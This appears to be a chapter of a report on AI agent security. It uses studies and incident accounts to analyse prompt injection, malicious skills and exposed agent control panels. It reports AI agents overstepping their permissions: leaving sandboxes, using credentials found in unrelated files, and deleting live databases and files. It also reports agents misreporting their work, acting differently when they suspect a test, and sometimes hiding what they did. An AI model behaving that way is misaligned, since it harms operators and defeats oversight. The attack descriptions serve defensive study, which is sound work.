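The success rates and costs discussed so far apply when nobody is trying to make the agent fail. But an agent that reads email or browses the web takes in text from strangers, some of whom may want to turn it against its operator. Agents have also exceeded their permissions with no attacker involved, often while struggling with a difficult task.

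### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

When the agent in the first example repaired average.py, the model received the operator's goal and the test output in one continuous text. A web page or an email enters the model's input in the same way. The model has to use the wording and markers in the text to work out which parts are instructions, and it can get this wrong. *Prompt injection* is text in a web page, message or file that a model wrongly treats as instructions from its operator.

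*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has only one input, so developers instead train it to give more weight to the operator's text. This helps, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that current models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

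An agent often has to follow some of the instructions it reads to do its job, so it can't protect itself from hostile ones by ignoring them all. An operator who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the steps in the manual. If the manual also contains an instruction to upload the operator's passwords, the agent should refuse. Both instructions come from the same page, so the agent has to judge which ones the operator would want it to follow.

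### When an agent can leak private data

Willison says an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and has some way to send data out.

Suppose the secretary of a choir runs an agent that answers the choir's email. The agent can read messages from anyone, open the members' phone list and send replies. A stranger writes to ask about rehearsal times and, in the same message, asks the agent for a copy of the phone list. If the model mistakes this for an instruction from the secretary, it attaches the list to its reply. The harness does not block the reply, because the secretary has allowed the agent to open the list and to send email.

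Taking away any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Without access to the phone list, the agent has nothing to leak. If the harness passes on only messages that members wrote, the stranger's request never reaches the model. If the agent can only draft replies, the list stays private unless the secretary sends the draft. Blocking every way for an agent to send data out is harder than it looks, though. Willison points out that an agent can leak data just by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click.

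The three conditions cover theft but not other kinds of damage. For example, an agent that can't send data out can still delete files if a stranger tells it to.

A loop can also meet all three conditions over several sessions. One session might read a web page and save a note about it. A later session, with no access to the web, might read that note, open private files and send email. Neither session meets all three conditions by itself, so an operator who checks each session separately could miss the danger.

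### What a loop adds

An agent that works through an inbox every night may read thousands of messages a month, while a chatbot asked to summarize a page reads only that page. Even if each hostile message has a small chance of making the agent fail, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of hostile messages it reads.

Anthropic has measured this chance for coding agents. Attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the older Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed the text in response to earlier failures, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and has since had two successors.

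If the attempts are independent, the formula for irreversible mistakes also gives the chance that at least one hostile message succeeds. The table treats Anthropic's two figures as rates per attempt and adds a much lower rate for comparison.

| Chance of success per hostile message | After 10 messages | After 100 messages | After 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.09% | 19% | 88% | nearly 100% |
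| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

By this formula, an attacker who made 200 attempts against Fable 5 would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. That is probably too high for a typical scenario, because successes tend to cluster in the scenarios where the model is weakest. Still, a success rate that seems negligible for a single attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. Willison makes the same complaint about commercial filters advertised as stopping 95% of attacks. An attacker has a 64% chance of getting past such a filter within 20 independent tries.

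Most loops face far fewer attacks than this. If an agent reads 200 web pages a day for a month and one page in 1,000 is hostile, it will read about six hostile pages. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.4% at Fable 5's rate and 12% at Opus 4.8's. A single operator might accept a 2.4% risk, but an attacker only has to write the page once to target many operators. If 1,000 operators ran similar loops with Fable 5, about 24 of them would suffer a successful attack that month.

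Models have probably become harder to fool. Syed and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks against an agent running on GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time. The tests are too different to measure the improvement by comparing that figure with 0.41%.

A successful injection lasts longer when the agent has memory. If the injected instruction gets into the agent's notes, the agent will read it in later sessions as something it wrote, and clearing the context window doesn't remove it. The attacker doesn't need to reach the agent again, and the hostile page may be gone by the time the instruction takes effect.

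The operator of an unsupervised loop may read only the agent's own summary of its work, which can be wrong. Digital Applied puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries in a coding test at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower rate, a loop that writes a summary every night would produce a dishonest one about every three weeks.

### Agent-Fence

The software around the model also affects how easily an attack succeeds. Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tested this in *AGENT-FENCE* (2026) by running eight agent designs, including AutoGPT and BabyAGI, on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each agent worked on 91 research questions with known answers and had to plan, find sources, answer, cite evidence and respond to follow-up questions.

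The researchers used 14 kinds of attack. They introduced hostile material gradually, without resetting the agent, through sources it would normally read, such as documents, tool results and messages from other agents. A run counted as a security break if the record showed, for example, that the agent had used a forbidden tool, obeyed someone without authority or stored a changed goal. A wrong answer counted only if the record linked it to the attack.

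AutoGPT had the highest average break rate (51%), and LangGraph, which gives the agent a more structured sequence of steps, had the lowest (29%). The table shows the averages for the attacks that worked best.

| Attack | Average break rate |
|---|---|
| Running up the operator's costs ("denial of wallet") | 62% |
| Confusing the agent about who has authority | 54% |
| Planting hostile passages in documents it retrieves | 47% |
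| Manipulating its plan | 44% |

The paper reports a figure below 20% for the attacks it labels "prompt injection". This is less reassuring than it sounds because the label leaves out hostile passages in retrieved documents, which the usual definition includes.

Some of the features that make loops useful also made them easier to attack. Turning off lasting memory in two of the designs reduced successful attacks through planted passages and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Preventing the agent from retrying failed steps made cost attacks less successful, while loosening the settings, such as by allowing more retries, raised their success rate from 58% to 81%. The settings made much less difference to attacks through planted passages and manipulated plans, so a spending limit would help control costs but would not prevent those attacks.

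The comparison between designs is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The paper labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which requires a break rate of at least 30%, yet it reports an average below 20% for that attack. The model is also small and old by current standards. Puppala and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a second model and found different rates but the same differences between designs.

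### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to everyday use. Six agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant program. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on a separate virtual machine and had email, chat, lasting memory and unrestricted use of the command line. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to find the agents' weaknesses.

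The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, several of which required no technical skill. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent handed over records of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number that appeared in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank account and medical details. Its refusal seems to have depended on how suspicious the request sounded rather than on what the answer would reveal.

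In one case, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After some discussion, it proposed resetting its entire email setup, asked the researcher twice for confirmation and went ahead without asking its owner. The owner lost the use of the account and had to reinstall the software. After the reset, the agent reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

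A permission prompt would have been useless here, because it only helps if the right person answers it. The vending machine agents showed a similar weakness when they accepted forged board minutes from a reporter. These agents can usually tell what someone is asking for but have trouble working out whether that person is entitled to it.

OpenClaw stores an agent's memory and operating instructions in files that the agent can edit, and adds the instructions to the model's input at every turn. By default, it also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check for work. If an attacker gets a hostile line into those files and the model has a 1% chance of acting on it at each check, the chance that the model acts on it at least once in a week (336 checks) is about 97%.

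The study looked for examples of weaknesses and, as Shapira and colleagues make clear, wasn't designed to measure how often agents fail. One example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Some attacks failed, including an injection broadcast to several agents and a request for help faking the sender of an email. The agents also acted on their own less than the setup suggests. People started most of their actions, the scheduled checks were often broken, and the agents asked for detailed instructions even when told to work autonomously. The results are therefore good evidence of what strangers can get from an agent with broad permissions, but weaker evidence about long unattended runs.

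### Overstepping with no attacker

Research on agent security has focused on hostile input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% studied attacks on what the model reads, and only four (4.7%) studied weaknesses in what the agent does, such as misusing tools or escaping from a sandbox. In 2026, much of the evidence on agents exceeding their permissions came from accidents during tests of their hacking skills.

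In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations.

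Anthropic later found a fourth case, which its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected Claude to the open internet. Someone reading only the instructions would have thought the targets were permitted. People made the setup error, but an agent that noticed signs of a real company's systems could have stopped.

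The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw similar behavior from Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and gave it internet access, as was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

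That is 21% of runs, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. The same rate shouldn't be expected from an agent that sorts invoices, because the task was to break into something and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. But these cases show that a model can do real harm while pursuing the goal its operator gave it. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

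The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes incidents in which the model overstepped, generally by taking reckless measures to complete a difficult task that the user had set. In one, a tester asked an early version to escape from a sandbox, and it leaked information in the process. In rare cases, early versions also seemed to hide what they had done.

Agents may be more likely to exceed their permissions when they run unattended. If nobody answers an agent's request for a missing password, the agent can still finish the task by using someone else's password that it finds in a file.

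### The weakened sandbox

To test whether models exceed their permissions, Anthropic weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
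| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The test measures whether a model stays within a boundary it could cross. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) accurately describes the result as a lower tendency to escape, but this doesn't imply a lower ability to escape. A model that doesn't use an easy way out of a sandbox might still be able to break out of a secured one, as OpenAI's models did. The count also doesn't distinguish between reading a harmless file and using a password that opens a company's database.

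The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be only two cases in 1,000 scenarios, which is too small to matter. The result is probably also relevant to the public model, Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable.

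A rate of 3.1% is still high for a long-running loop. If an agent came across such an opening in 50 separate tasks and used it at that rate, the chance of at least one violation would be 79%. Most real tasks presumably offer fewer openings than a test designed to include them. An operator can't estimate the real risk without knowing how often the agent will find something it shouldn't use.

### When the model suspects a test

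The 3.1% figure is also hard to apply outside tests because Mythos 5.2's output often includes suspicions that it is being tested. Pogorelec reports that these appeared more often than in the output of other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks they make the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more detailed measurement from Anthropic's general audits of the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that treating the situation as a test had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In a UK government test, reported in the AI Security Institute's *How AI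 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic says very little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The effect could be large. Suppose the model suspects a test in a share *a* of the scenarios, oversteps at rate *s* in those and at rate *u* in the rest. The measured rate is then

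*as* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If the model never oversteps when it is suspicious, *s* is zero, and a measured rate of 3.1% implies the following rates when it isn't suspicious:

| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Rate of overstepping in the others |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is an extreme case. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it or acting on it, and both shares come from tests other than the sandbox. But the table shows how much the answer depends on unpublished information.

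A model that suspects a test could also behave worse, just as it might lie more freely to suppliers it thinks are fictional. The four incidents at Anthropic happened after the company had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation. If Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary only when it took the scenario for a game, its rate of doing so in real work could be close to zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes among the limitations of its safety case.

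Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole improvement since Mythos 5. For it to do so, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 92% of the scenarios and never overstep in those, while still overstepping 39% of the time in the rest. Opus 5.5 also makes this explanation less likely, because it scored lower for test awareness in the audits but overstepped in only 3.3% of scenarios.

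## Accidents: files and databases destroyed by agents

The weakened-sandbox test measured how often a model crosses a boundary that testers set. Nobody counts this in ordinary use, so most of the evidence on accidents comes from users' complaints about what an agent did to their files.

### What users report

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) documents 547 safety failures, defined as unintended harm during normal work, which excludes attacks. The study started with 16,586 issues (public problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub) about 13 coding models and tools. A vote among three open language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers then removed installation errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs.

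The researchers sorted the incidents into 33 risk types, using a list they built from the incidents and 185 research papers. The table shows the five most common.

| Risk type | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating an instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% | Told not to change existing code, an agent edited a configuration file |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
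| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | An agent left its permitted folder and edited another project |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | An agent relied on eight-day-old notes and tried to overwrite a working system |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | An agent said it had undone a change when it had not |

The paper's text ranks deception fourth, but forgetting is slightly more common in its own counts. "Deception" here means only that an agent claimed to have done something without evidence of having done it, whatever its intent.

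One incident can have several labels, so the categories overlap and their shares can't be added up. The incidents have at least 993 risk-type labels in total, or about 1.8 per incident. The first and last examples in the table, for instance, come from the same complaint, in which the agent's edit also stopped a live web service from starting.

In checks on 69 issues, two other reviewers almost always chose the same labels as the lead researcher. This shows the labels are consistent, but the reviewers worked from users' own accounts of what happened and could not verify them.

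Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 incidents (60%) as high or critical, meaning that the damage was irreversible or took a lot of work to repair. Few people file a public report about a small mistake, so this figure doesn't show that most agent mistakes are severe. The sample also leaves out successful runs, damage that nobody noticed and most of what happens inside companies. Claude Code accounts for many of the incidents, which the researchers attribute to its popularity.

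More than 65% of the incidents happened while an agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. The researchers conclude that the risk of a catastrophic failure grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them. But the share may be high because people often give agents these tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how often any kind of task fails.

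Some harm is also slow to appear. One developer asked Claude Code to set up a database for 35 megabytes of test data. It chose one that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

### A security company's count

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 188 incidents in which an AI system harmed an organization with no attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data-security company that benefits if customers worry about agents. They gathered 7,246 public records from incident databases, the security press and online discussions, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand.

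The total is not a reliable count of agent accidents. The three main categories add up to 218, not 188, and the post doesn't explain the difference. The collection includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic and a customer database that was open to the public, which is not a case of an agent taking a harmful action. Three cases listed separately involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so some may be retellings of one story.

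Cyera's 65 cases of deletion are more relevant here. In one, a user left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted much of a Windows drive, including applications and user profiles. Both collections draw on complaints about Claude Code, so they may count some of the same incidents.

### Two live databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Al Hasan and Biswas say it had run unauthorized commands. The agent had evidently been told about the freeze, but nothing technically blocked its commands.

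Much more detail is available about the deletion of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). Car-rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

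The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor's coding tool, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a way to do this and found a token, which is a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

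Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered narrower tokens, but admits that its website did not make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

Crane mentions no permission prompt, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. But the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless someone requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

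The deletion also erased the volume's regular backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Crane published his account before the recovery, so articles based on it can overstate the final loss. A month after the deletion, Cyera's post still described some data as permanently lost.

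Other customers could not rely on a similar recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had lost a volume around 13 April asked for any surviving snapshot. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently. Neither the customer nor the employee said whether a person or an agent had sent the command.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made this way, as they already could on its website. This doesn't cover every accident. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside a database asked for the same help. The reply was that PocketOS was a very different case because the agent there had deleted the volume itself.

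### Files lost during routine jobs

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and articles in other outlets repeated the claim, but its only source is the developer's post, which the developer has since deleted.

The fullest retelling is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair the copies and test them without touching the originals. Ten such jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 folder links.

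The agent's clean-up script deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were supposed to go, because it treated a folder link as a real folder. A folder link looks like an ordinary folder but only points to another one. If a test copy contains a link called "prices" that points to the live price data, removing the link does no harm, but a script that treats the link as a real folder will first delete the live files inside it. According to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the faulty script itself.

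Git, the developer's version-control program, could still list thousands of file names, but it could not restore the files because the script had also destroyed the contents Git had stored. Reddit users largely blamed the developer for neglecting basic precautions.

The ten earlier successes were too few to show that the agent was safe. It is unclear whether the developer approved the script before it ran. A permission prompt might not have helped, because the developer wanted the agent to clear out the test copy and the danger came from where the links pointed.

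Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported in November 2026 that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story publicly as a warning. This report also rests on one person's account, though Baude gave it under his own name. It is unclear what access Claude had and whether Baude approved its commands, but renumbering pages did not require deleting anything.

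### The television season

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. The story spread through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

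The broadcaster, TV4, denies that an agent deleted a season of its reality series (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). It blames human error and a failed backup, and says the season needs a complete re-edit (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). TV4 is better placed to know than an outsider, though it also has a reputation to protect. Unless stronger evidence appears, this shouldn't count as an agent accident. In both versions, there was no working backup, so the mistake caused months of extra work.

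### How small jobs become large losses

In several of these cases, the agent was wrong about where its command would apply, mistaking a live volume for part of the staging environment or a link for an ordinary folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion caused by a mix-up between variables, the named values in a program.

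Such mistakes are hard to spot because the command may be reasonable for the place where the agent thinks it is working. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person approving it would have seen that it deleted something, but would have had to look up the string to learn that the volume was the live database.

The damage depends on what the agent can access. Without the PocketOS token, an agent could have made the same wrong guess and done no harm. In one of the GitHub complaints, an agent investigating a login error also searched for credentials. It found secret keys in a file on the developer's computer and sent them to an outside service. The risk of such accidents grows the longer an agent runs.

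Watching the agent may not prevent losses, because deletions happen so fast. In the September case, Claude Code deleted about 470 live files a second. If it worked at a steady pace, a developer who took 15 seconds to notice and stop it would have lost about 7,000 files. With PocketOS there was nothing to interrupt, since the agent sent one command and Railway's system carried out the deletion.

Misleading reports make some accidents worse, but the best-known cases don't show this well. Claude told the developer in September, "I broke something", and Baude's agent also admitted what it had done. In the GitHub data, however, Al Hasan and Biswas counted, besides deception, 53 incidents with fabricated evidence, such as a fake test log, and 50 in which the agent wrongly assured the user that its work was sound. Depending on how much these categories overlap, between 16% and 35% of all the incidents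 involved at least one kind of misleading report. News coverage may favor frank apologies because they make good headlines, while damage that an agent hides is less likely to be reported.

An agent's apology is also weak evidence of why it acted. A model asked to explain itself writes a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. In another GitHub complaint, the agent first produced a false version history to explain a crash it had caused, and later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. The record of commands is better evidence. In the PocketOS case, Crane and Abdelwahab both published the command that deleted the volume.

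### The missing denominator

People delete databases too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted a $124 billion fund's systems. No AI agent was reported to be involved. Copies in another region did not protect the fund, but a backup with a different company did. If TV4 is right, a person also caused the Swedish loss. Agent accidents may get more attention simply because they are new.

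Nobody has published a rate of wrongful deletions per hour of agent work, or a comparable rate for people. The growing number of reports isn't enough to work out the rate for agents. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when companies were also adopting coding agents much more widely. If agent work grew faster than accidents did, agents caused fewer accidents per hour even though reports increased.

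Surveys also don't measure how often agents destroy data. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which the security company Token Security commissioned, about two-thirds of organizations reported an agent-related security incident in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* lists data exposure, disruption and financial losses among the results, so the figure covers more than deletions. It also counts affected organizations, not incidents per hour of agent work. If each organization ran agents for 1,000 hours a year and incidents occurred at random, two-thirds would correspond to an average of one incident per 910 hours. If each ran them for a million hours, the average would be one per 910,000 hours.

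Even a rate per hour could mislead, because an agent may do more work in an hour than a person does. For example, an agent might wrongly delete something important once in 100,000 hours of running, and a person once in 300,000 hours of work. If the agent does five hours' worth of human work in each hour, it makes one such mistake per 500,000 hours' worth of work, fewer than the person makes for the same amount of work, even though its hourly rate is three times as high.

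A fair comparison would cover agents and people doing similar tasks on the same systems, with the same permissions to delete. It would include all tasks, even successful ones, and all wrong deletions, even those caught or reversed. It would also account for how hard the damage is to repair, since an agent that often deletes scratch files may be preferable to a person who once deletes a database. For agents, the records should also show the model, the harness and whether anyone approved the commands.

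Randomly assigning tasks to agents or people would be the cleanest way to compare how often each makes serious deletions, but these are probably too rare for most companies to measure this way. If people made such a mistake in one task out of 10,000 and agents in two, researchers would need more than 200,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Hosting companies are better placed to collect the data. Railway's customers can now undo a deletion within 48 hours, so the share of deletions they undo would give a rough rate of mistakes, excluding those nobody notices in time. To compare agents with people, Railway would also need to know whether an agent or a person sent each request. In April its system could not distinguish between them, and it handled the PocketOS agent's command like one from any other program with a valid token.

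## Security problems seen in public use: exposed assistants and criminal use

Agents in public use also face strangers who want to exploit them, whereas the deletions described so far involved no attacker and the hostile instructions came mostly from researchers. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, the assistant program that Shapira and colleagues tested in *Agents of Chaos*. In early 2026, tens of thousands of copies were reachable from the open internet. Over roughly the same period, spies and criminals started running language models in autonomous loops themselves.

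### An assistant that stays on

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot, but Steinberger dropped that name after a trademark complaint from Anthropic. It became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

OpenClaw is free and runs on its owner's computer or a rented server. The owner connects it to a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, then gives it instructions through a messaging app like Signal or Telegram. The harness runs in the background and checks for work every half hour, so the agent can act while its owner is asleep. Owners commonly let it use their email, calendars and messaging accounts, since it can't do much for them otherwise. Companies run Dots and Muse for their users, but an OpenClaw owner has to secure the machine themselves.

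The program spread very quickly. By 2 March 2026, GitHub users had given it 247,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, and copied its code 47,700 times. Stars show curiosity more than use, but small businesses and freelancers did use the program for tasks such as researching possible customers.

Owners can add *skills* to the agent. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions for a particular job. One for booking train tickets might tell the agent which website to use and how to fill in the form. Anyone who writes a skill is therefore giving instructions to other people's agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. Once installed, it can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

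### Control panels that strangers could reach

An owner manages OpenClaw through a control panel, which is a web page with settings and a chat window. A stranger who gets into the panel can give the agent instructions as the owner would, without having to fool the model through prompt injection. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organization, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels. The researcher could read the stored passwords for connected services and take full control of the container (a kind of sandbox) in which the agent ran.

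Security companies then scanned the internet for OpenClaw panels and found far more. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports more than 21,000. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) gives the exact number and explains that Censys searched for web pages with the program's earlier names in their titles. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports a scan by Bitsight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers one by SecurityScorecard, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports a later, higher total from the same company. The last figure in the table comes from CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

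| Company | Date of count | Reachable installations |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February 2026 | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | Later update | More than 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 |

It is uncertain whether exposure was rising or falling, because the companies used different methods and Censys seems to have changed its method between January and March. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell sharply after a peak in February. Censys's March count is less than half of SecurityScorecard's highest count, but almost three times Censys's January count. Tens of thousands of installations were still reachable after two months of warnings.

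Most of the reachable panels Censys found in January still required an access token, according to eSecurity Planet. But a token offers little protection if a software flaw lets an attacker bypass it, and SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it found to be vulnerable. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attackers could completely take over 12,812 of them, or about a third of the installations.

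These scans count exposed installations, not break-ins. SecurityScorecard came closest to finding evidence of break-ins when it matched 549 installations, about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. Even those matches are ambiguous, because an internet address could have been linked to a breach before its current user installed OpenClaw, for instance if a hosting company had rented it to somebody else.

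The sources also disagree about whose fault the exposure was. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports SecurityScorecard's finding that OpenClaw opened its panel to every network by default. According to eSecurity Planet, the panel by default accepts connections only from the same computer, and owners expose it for convenience. Perhaps the two descriptions fit different versions or ways of installing the program. The difference matters because the developers could fix a bad default for all new installations at once, but if owners exposed the panel themselves, thousands of them would each have to change their settings.

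### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users get many of their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. According to SC Media, Oren Yomtov of Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on it with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 had instructions to first install supposedly necessary software that actually steals data from Apple computers (The Hacker News, 2026).

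Nearly all the malicious skills Koi found came from one campaign. Only 6 of the other 2,522 skills were malicious, about 1 in 420. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, compared 2,556 skills with a standard list of security risks and judged 49 (1.9%) likely to be malicious. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the first few weeks to be malicious.

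These estimates differ by a factor of nine. The auditors may have used different definitions, and they examined different sets of skills. The share can also change quickly when one campaign uploads a few hundred skills or ClawHub removes them. An owner who picked ten skills at random would have a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi's rate and an 18% chance at the academic rate. Owners don't pick at random, and popular skills may well be safer. But the campaign gave its skills names that suggested something useful, such as summarizing YouTube videos, so install counts would be a better measure of the danger.

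The main campaign was also fairly ordinary crime. It used people's interest in agents to get them to install a password stealer, as criminals have long done with fake games and video players. A skill that makes the agent itself act against its owner is a newer problem. Cisco's researchers tested one that sent data to outsiders without the user noticing.

### The Moltbook database

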